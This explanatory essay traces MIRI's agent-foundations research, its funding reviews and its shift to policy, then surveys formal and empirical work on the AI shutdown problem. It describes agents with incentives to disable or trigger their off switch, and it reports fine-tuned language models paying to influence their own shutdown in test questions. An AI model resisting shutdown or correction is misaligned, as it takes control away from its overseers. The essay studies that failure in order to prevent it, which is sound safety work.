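In 2016, before logical induction was published, Open Philanthropy made a thorough attempt to judge MIRI's research to decide how much money to give the institute. Open Philanthropy was run jointly by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It published its reasoning at length because other donors also found the work hard to assess. MIRI's leaders later gave up on two lines of research, for reasons other than the funder's.

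### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially noteworthy. All five were HRAD research. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The funder had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might contribute. Older papers might also have included work with Paul Christiano, who was by then advising the funder.

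The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and each written work was read by two of them. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote anonymous reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make advanced AI safer. At the end, the funder's staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

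The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof-checking system that reasons about its own logic. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the overall output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

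The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to making AI safe. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, within twenty years and by deep learning. Ten years later, developers build the most capable systems with deep learning, so this case now looks probable.

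Open Philanthropy acknowledged several limits of its review. Professors can tell whether a theorem was hard to prove, but they have no special knowledge of whether it will matter to machines that nobody has built. The funder called its judgment of relevance "particularly tentative" and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The prediction came true, but this is little evidence of progress, because people doing weak research could have made the same prediction with equal confidence.

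Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, though it remained unconvinced of the value of the technical work. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave the money mainly because its assessment might be mistaken, few other people were working on the dangers of advanced AI, and MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values since at least 2001. It was paying partly for MIRI's past influence and for variety in the field.

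MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. But it defended two papers that the reviewers thought unimportant, one on assigning consistent probabilities to mathematical statements and one on learning from correct answers that may arrive after arbitrarily long delays. MIRI said these papers had led directly to logical induction. It concluded that either it had explained them badly or nobody could have seen their importance from the papers alone.

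This defense gained some support the next year. Open Philanthropy renewed its funding earlier than planned and raised it to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). The main cause was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Its advisers' views still left it skeptical on balance, but it now felt much surer that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One review of one result thus did a great deal to raise the annual grant to two and a half times its earlier size, which suggests how unsettled the first verdict on quality was. The review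 did much less to answer the doubt about relevance.

### Dewey's three reservations

Between the two grants, Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own analysis of HRAD. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar ideals are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they have no description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it, but he doubted that HRAD would supply that description.

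Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to real machines. As he understood it, HRAD aims at a complete set of axioms for some part of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He looked for a case where someone had used such axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one, and found none. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was claiming much more than that for its theories. He also worried that an approximation of the ideal that computers could run might lose most of the properties that made it attractive. And even if a neural network that learns to predict its next input could be described as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, the description might not help anyone understand how the network works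 or how it could fail. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25 percent.

His second reservation was that so few AI researchers had become advocates of HRAD. MIRI is outside academia and its researchers write in an unfamiliar style, which might explain some of the indifference, but Dewey doubted that it explained most of it. The 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, which they would have been less likely to do if the style had put them off. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so they were willing to listen to MIRI.

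Because of these two doubts, Dewey gave HRAD about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI. This estimate was conditional on HRAD reaching a high level of maturity while people did relatively little other alignment research.

Dewey's third reservation was that a reasonable amount of another kind of research would leave little for HRAD to add. He favored training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to come out of a series of steps that people had each endorsed. He borrowed Christiano's argument that such a system needs only a vague understanding of people to start with. Even a poor model of what its users want would be enough for it to avoid killing them and to ask when in doubt, and asking would improve the model. This reservation lowered Dewey's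 credence in HRAD being very helpful to about 10 percent, the figure he thought should guide decisions.

A 10 percent chance was enough for him to want the work to continue. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, so money spent on it would make more difference if it turned out to matter. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence, and he was ambivalent about expanding it. He also thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1 percent chance that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was.

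Dewey made an exception for decision theory. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on it was "a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory", mostly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously studied it told him so. Yet few professional philosophers had become advocates of it, which he blamed on communication and social dynamics. This counts against his second reservation, since it shows that experts can overlook good work from MIRI. Dewey recognized this, but answered that he knew of no comparable group of informed outsiders who would vouch for HRAD. The anonymous reviewer who admired logical induction, and whose review prompted the larger grant later that year, partly filled that gap for one result. Dewey's exception also concerned only philosophy, and a theory can advance the study of rational choice without helping anyone align a machine.

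### What MIRI and other readers answered

Soares replied in the comments that Dewey had summarized MIRI's argument decently, but he softened one step of it. He did not think every minor mistake in an advanced system would be disastrous. He had in mind decisions that look small early on and cause serious problems later. For example, the designers of the C programming language decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He also did not expect most failed projects to end in catastrophe. He thought a team trying to build very capable AI would most likely fail to build it, or would see clearly that its system was misaligned and be unable to work out a remedy in reasonable time. HRAD was meant to help in the second case, because he expected such remedies to be especially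 hard to improvise late in development.

Soares accepted that AIXI had had little influence on practice, and explained that it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers justify many of their methods in Bayesian terms, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Logical induction is such a theory, but it has had no clear use of that kind so far.

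Another reader questioned whether a theory has to describe a whole system before it can help. When several processes in a computer share the same data, they can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Engineers avoid these errors with temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". These rules are useful even though they don't cover the program's speed or user interface. HRAD might likewise yield exact requirements for part of an AI system. Dewey found the comparison interesting, and it weakens his demand for examples of complete descriptions in use. It fits current AI less well, because engineers write the processes that temporal logic describes, while gradient descent produces the steps that a neural network follows.

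Another reader argued that Christiano's approach might look more promising than HRAD only because far fewer people had examined it. Christiano largely agreed, but said that his approach was concrete enough to criticize, since he was already writing code, and that MIRI's would face many of the same difficulties. The same reader later pointed out that all four advisers in the 2016 review had a machine learning background or favored machine learning approaches, so they might share a blind spot. Someone replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach.

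Much of the disagreement was about how bad the alternatives were. Christiano gave his own approach roughly even odds of working, and described MIRI's opinion of it as "obviously not". Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, thought this was about right. Dewey's 10 percent is reasonable if Christiano was right about the odds, but if MIRI was right, even a long shot like HRAD could be the best option available. Dewey's reasons for doubting that HRAD would apply don't settle who was right. It was still unclear in 2020 what the two sides disagreed about, so *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a summary of the public debate, laid out several possible versions of the dispute.

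### The program that MIRI kept private

By then MIRI was putting much of its effort elsewhere. In 2017 it began a new program based on ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described one of the program's themes as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace methods like gradient descent. MIRI wanted a way to build capable systems that people could understand and align from the start. The program also looked for parts of thinking that could be transparent in themselves, and ran experiments on some specific alignment problems. Soares hoped to hire people who wanted to attack conceptual confusions with software and experiments, so the program was more practical than the theorems Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) nevertheless counts it as deconfusion, alongside the older research, which continued.

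Outsiders know little more than these themes, because MIRI kept the results private under its 2018 policy. The policy makes particular sense for this program, since a good replacement for gradient descent could be a major advance in capability. But it meant nobody outside MIRI could review the work as the professors had reviewed the five papers.

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported that progress was steady but that the concrete results so far were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They had lost much of their hope partly because the work was moving too slowly for how soon they thought human-level AI might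 arrive. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, some moved to other experiments, and some left.

Since the results are private, nobody outside MIRI can choose between Soares's three explanations. The failure is relevant to the precise specification claim because MIRI sought foundations for roughly the kind of agent that claim describes, and after about three years its leaders did not have them. That is some evidence that such foundations are hard to find, or at least that MIRI's approach was poor. It is much less informative about the theorems on belief and decision, which were separate work.

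MIRI kept publishing on agent foundations throughout. In its 2018 fundraiser, it listed several small new results and promised larger ones, including a paper on learned optimizers. In 2020 it named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Each took up a problem from *Embedded Agency*, and Soares's verdict of failure covered neither. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed line between the agent and its environment, with information crossing it through a stable channel. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without that assumption, so the line depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for an agent whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one, which is the problem Emmy faces when she tries to learn.

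### The turn to policy in 2024

MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned toward policy and public communication in 2023. In a December 2024 status report, MIRI (2024) said it had concluded that technical research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgment covered the whole field, including the machine learning research that Open Philanthropy's advisers preferred to HRAD. MIRI now thought a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the development of the most advanced AI, and it made persuading them its main task.

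The leaders' forecasts explain some of the urgency. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AI reached human level. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave another reason for the change, unrelated to the quality of the research. After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so campaigning looked more promising.

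MIRI's new plan did not include the agent foundations team. In a 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. The newsletter called the team's work "stellar". One reader had drafted an open letter against the split but changed his mind after talking to the team. He decided that the team would be better off in an organization that believed in its research, where it could raise its own money and set its own agenda.

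MIRI's stated reason in 2024 differed from Open Philanthropy's in 2016. The advisers and Dewey mostly doubted that even a finished HRAD theory would apply to the systems people were going to build. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that researchers would get far enough in time. Neither group said that the published theorems were wrong. The closest criticism was Soares's remark that the theory behind the private program might have been flawed.

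If the research is merely too slow, a long halt in AI development, which MIRI now wants, would make it worth funding again. If the theory doesn't apply, a halt would help only if people used the time to develop a kind of AI that the theory describes.

A reader of the newsletter made much the same point, asking why an organization that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research the pause was for. Someone from MIRI answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research, so lack of time was probably not the whole explanation. Bourgon's account of the new strategy suggests another reason. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people at their present level of ability should not try to align superhuman AI, and should first find ways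 to make themselves more intelligent. On that view, extra years alone would not be enough. The reader argued that more intelligent successors would presumably still want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

### What people said of the team afterwards

At the end of 2025, during MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, a possible donor asked which of its past projects had been clear successes. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said it had produced a great deal of good research, with many of its ideas becoming foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also recalled an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 that they considered the right bet, though it led to essentially nothing. The employee was praising their own organization while it was raising money, and didn't name any particular idea. The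 praise may still be accurate, since an idea can change how people talk without affecting what they build.

Outside opinion in 2026 was divided. In the discussion below his retrospective *What just happened* (2026), Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, defended MIRI's old plan because it "failed gracefully". The plan's first step was to understand agents, and while that step was incomplete, MIRI was not spending large sums to build powerful systems that it didn't understand. One of the field's early contributors, whose main result concerned programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, disagreed that agent foundations had much practical importance. Like Dewey, he doubted that it applied to the alignment of the AI systems now under development, but he valued it as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy.

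The safety research that AI companies publish gives a rough measure of how far such work reached them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them into eleven categories based on existing research agendas and conversations with experts. Agent foundations is not one of the categories. The closest is "safety by design", which covers work on building systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs about their behavior, and it has two papers, or 3 percent. The category for improving the use of human feedback, which is nearest to the approach Dewey favored, has 31, and the one for working out what happens inside neural networks has 19.

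Delaney and colleagues put each paper in only one category and could not include unpublished research, so their count misses some work. Three papers are about AI systems that seek power, a subject on which agent theory has had some influence. The companies also had commercial reasons for their choices, since training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues expected the companies' incentives to work on safety by design to stay weak, and warned that this work might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. The small number therefore shows only that the three companies published almost nothing resembling the theory up to the middle of 2024, not that the theory has no value.

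## The shutdown problem: from a formal puzzle to trained agents

Corrigibility has the clearest path from a formal puzzle to trained agents of any topic on MIRI's early agenda. Dewey noted in his 2017 assessment of HRAD that researchers outside MIRI had been willing to take it up. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the concept of an agent that accepts correction or shutdown, repairs safety measures that break or at least reports them, and makes sure that people can still correct any new system it builds.

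Programmers can stop and rewrite an ordinary program, whatever is wrong with it. A system more capable than its programmers might be able to prevent that, and Soares and colleagues argued that it would usually have a reason to. An agent that maximizes expected utility judges every future by its current utility function, and for almost any such function it can do better by staying on. Later theorems about power-seeking made this point more general. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct for this, since even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off.

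### Why an agent would care about its own off switch

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a single shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down safely. The obvious plan is for the agent to maximize U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise.

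Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, shutdown is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. Making shutdown worth more can reverse the problem. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent wants the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it may do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results.

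They asked for a utility function that meets five requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent the press and no incentive to cause it. It should build other agents only if those agents obey the button too. In every other respect it should maximize U_N.

Soares and colleagues found two simple remedies inadequate. The first is to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still gains by keeping people away from the button would search for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail. They compared this remedy to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The second remedy is to make the agent unsure what its goal is, so that it learns from people. They imagined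 an agent that tries to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction and studies people to learn what produces it. The agent might learn which drugs satisfy people most, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

### Utility indifference and what it costs

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a more promising remedy called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the value of shutdown so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. For each first action a, the correction is

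f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

and the agent receives U_S + f(a) if someone presses the button. In the example, f = 10 − 2 = 8, so shutdown is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as normal operation. The agent now has no reason to pay anything to block the button or to get it pressed. Soares and colleagues also proved that it does shut down when someone presses it. The correction has to follow the agent's prospects as they change, since an agent that started out indifferent and then won the lottery would have a reason to stay on.

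An agent with this correction can fail the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making the button stop them would lower the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.99. If the agent includes this feature, shutdown is worth 2 and the correction is 7.99, so the agent gets 9.99 whether or not someone presses the button. If it leaves the feature out, the machines will keep running after a shutdown, an outcome to which U_S might assign −1,000. But the correction then rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and the agent gets 10 either way, so it leaves the feature out. Because the correction makes up for any damage the agent does to its own ability to shut down, the agent will accept any amount of such damage for even the smallest gain in normal operation.

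A second, stranger flaw is that, before the button question is settled, an indifferent agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands. A more powerful agent that reasoned the same way could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after every outcome except the best.

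Soares and colleagues thought that a better account of counterfactuals might fix the second flaw, but they saw the first as central to the method. They concluded that the problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) credits them with a first formal step and returns to the idea of an uncertain agent. A robot might consider an action equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner. It expects 0 if it acts at once and gets 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits for an owner who knows the action's value, she lets it act if the value is 10 and turns it off if the value is −10, so it expects 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch alone. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that it is right, which was the weakness in the drug example.

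### Three theorems and a checklist

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the problem beyond agents that maximize expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy some modest-looking conditions. In each theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one.

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what happens with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Three of the theorem's six conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

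An agent could escape this result if it had no preference about shutdown, but the Second Theorem shows that this is rarely possible. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option would make it prefer that one. In Thornley's example, an agent can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts, and for a given running time it prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Since it prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two, it must also prefer the long run with three to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36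 pairs of a short run and a long one.

The Third Theorem concerns patience. Any useful agent will sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather find no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none later. Thornley showed that it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the next step. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button.

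Thornley offered the theorems as a checklist. Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Training it to dislike tampering is the natural choice, but Thornley doubted that anyone could verify that the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or a large enough prize might outweigh its dislike.

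In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that people fear something, and an agent that cares even partly about people would take that into account. Getting from the theorem to a catastrophe requires assuming that the agent barely cares what people want, but Thornley argued only that perfect alignment would be hard. This is a good objection to using the theorems as evidence that disaster is likely. But people most need a shutdown button when a system's goals have gone badly wrong, and the objection has less force for an engineer who wants the system to stop even then.

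### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley chose to give up completeness. People's preferences often have gaps. Someone may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and a musician, and still have none after the law firm adds a hundred dollars to its offer. If that person were exactly indifferent at first, the extra hundred dollars would make them prefer law.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have such gaps between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, so the fact-finder still wants five facts more than four. But it has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, however many facts each contains. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length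 Trajectories, or POST. "Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Real agents rarely get to pick an exact length, since almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely each length is. Suppose an agent is summarizing a legal case. It has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, which would allow a summary that scores 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, which would allow a score of 9. It can spend effort on managing its running time, which changes the chances to 25 and 75 percent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximizer makes the change. A neutral agent compares the options length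 by length and leaves the chances alone, because the change lowers the score at both lengths, from 3 to 1 and from 9 to 7.

In a simpler version of the argument, a person who could freely choose either of two options tosses a coin instead. If they then pay someone to bias the coin, they are wasting money. An agent would make the same mistake if it picked lengths at random when the choice was free, but gave something up to change the odds when it wasn't. Thornley expects training for general competence to remove this mistake.

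### The money-pump argument

Decision theorists have a standard argument against incomplete preferences. Suppose the fact-finder has a short run with five facts. It has no preference between this and a long run with three, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the long run with three and a short run with four, so it may swap again, ending up with four facts in a short run when it could have kept five. A trader could charge it a small fee to go back to five, then repeat the cycle and collect the fee each time. The usual conclusion is that a rational agent must have complete preferences. The argument matters especially for AI, because training that rewards success would tend to remove any habit that wastes an agent's resources.

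Thornley replies that the gaps permit these swaps but don't require them. An agent can have a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the short run with five facts, it will refuse the short run with four, so the pump stops and the agent keeps its gaps without losing anything.

The reply works against the pump, but after the first swap the agent will refuse every short run with fewer than five facts. As long as it remembers the offer, it acts as though it preferred the long run to all of these. A particular history of offers could therefore give an agent something like a preference about length, which POST was meant to rule out. It is an open question whether this would happen often enough to matter outside constructed examples.

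### Training for neutrality

Unlike many proposals about shutdown, this one has an obvious translation into machine learning, because developers can observe how long an agent runs and reward it accordingly. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested the idea on very simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The board has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is the 2 in a short run and the 3 in a long one.

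They let the agent play the same board many times in a row and made each reward depend on the lengths it had already chosen. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that an agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which Thornley and colleagues set at 0.9. If the agent's first run was long, the multiplier for a second long run is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and the multiplier for a short one is 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as that length allows. They call the scheme Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

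They scored the agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time, about 0.47 for one that chooses the same length 90 percent of the time, and 0 for one that always chooses the same length.

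Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the delay button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the 3-coin when they pressed it and the 2-coin when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. The reward also worked with rough estimates of what each episode length was worth. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the coin at one length was worth ten times as much as the coin at the other, or a tenth as much. Still, each agent memorized a single board, and its policy was a table of probabilities.

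*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and to boards that the agents had not seen in training. With two standard training algorithms, DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on new boards, against 0 for ordinary agents. The DReST agents were also 11 and 17 percent more useful on these boards, which surprised the researchers. Ordinary agents did better on the training boards, so random choice probably kept the DReST agents from memorizing them.

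The same team also fine-tuned language models. In their first report, in April, one model reached near-maximum neutrality. In October they found that the order of the answer options had produced part of this result, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each of the 2,048 training questions describes a task and asks the model to choose when it will shut down and how good its work will be. On new kinds of task, neutrality was 0.02 to 0.06 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.65 to 0.88 with DReST. A model that chose perfectly at random would have scored only about 0.90, because the estimate uses eight answers per question. All the models almost always chose the better work for a given length.

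The more important test used a kind of question the models had not been trained on. The questions resembled the legal-summary example and let the model pay to change the odds of an early shutdown. In a second version, paying gained the model very little. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid to influence its shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary fine-tuning | Small gain, DReST |
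|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST made every model less willing to pay, as the theory predicts for a system that moves toward POST. Added randomness doesn't explain all of the drop, because randomness pulls a share toward 50 percent and two models fell below 50 percent on the small-gain test. But on the main test, all four models still paid about two times in three or more. The models were also answering written questions about imaginary shutdowns, and an agent with real tools and a real chance to keep itself running might behave differently. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents in more realistic settings.

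Thorstad raises a different problem, that neutral agents can forgo large rewards. Suppose a game lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more, in which the agent can reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and takes both coins, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, even if the second coin is worth a thousand times as much as the first. The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss because it compares an agent only with others that ran equally long. Thornley and colleagues chose it because rewarding total coin value would teach agents to prefer long runs. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in the ordinary sense when run lengths are uncertain, but no experiment has tested this.

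The requirement that utility indifference failed to meet, that an agent not build helpers that resist shutdown, is also a problem for POST. When a reader asked whether a POST agent might build such helpers, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee it won't. He expected that the agent would find it easiest to copy itself, which would make the helpers neutral too, and that hiding what it was doing wouldn't be worthwhile. His answer is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an agent that has some other reason to build a different kind of helper.

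### A proof for agents that ask first

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements at once in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He first proves that no single reward function can do so in every environment of a broad class in which an agent can tamper with its reward. He then splits the agent's goal into five utilities, ranked in this order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task well.

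The agent adds up the five utilities, weighted so that a lower one can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the weights are 44, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so an agent that doesn't wait loses 2 × 44 = 88. It could gain at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 2 × 10 = 85 from truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it always waits. Nayebi proves that in a game with one move, the best policy meets every requirement except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there.

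This safety requires constant supervision, because the agent asks before each action. Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and the reverse. His proof that people gain on average assumes an overseer who turns the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

Agents that act over many steps are harder to handle. Nayebi allows for small errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning, requires any agent it creates to inherit the same five utilities, and gives an upper limit on the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The result requires every safety margin to be larger than 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is roughly the sum of the weights and γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. The smallest margin is below the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of W because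 the first three are larger, so the condition can hold only if γ is under 1/9. The limit on failures also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step, which multiplies the errors by more than 380 million over ten steps. The theorem therefore covers only extremely impatient agents over short periods, which fits Thornley's finding of a trade-off between patience and easy shutdown.

Nayebi suggests signals from which developers could train each utility in present-day language models, but he didn't do the training. He describes the remaining problem, getting those signals right, as ordinary machine learning. Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to tampering apply here too, since a learned habit of deferring to people could also be too narrow or too weak. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that someone may have altered, whether it will ever misbehave, though checks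 over a fixed number of steps remain possible.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar design from a different starting point. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know, and it combines the uncertainty of the off-switch game with Thornley's incomplete preferences.

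### Where the idea went

Researchers have recorded several leading AI models resisting shutdown in artificial tests, so the problem is no longer purely hypothetical. Papers on AI testing and law now cite the formal work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, cites both the 2015 paper and Thornley's theorems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper about courts and regulators ordering AI agents to halt, explains the three theorems to lawyers. These citations show that people who test and regulate AI know the formal work, but not that it changed the tests or the legal proposals.

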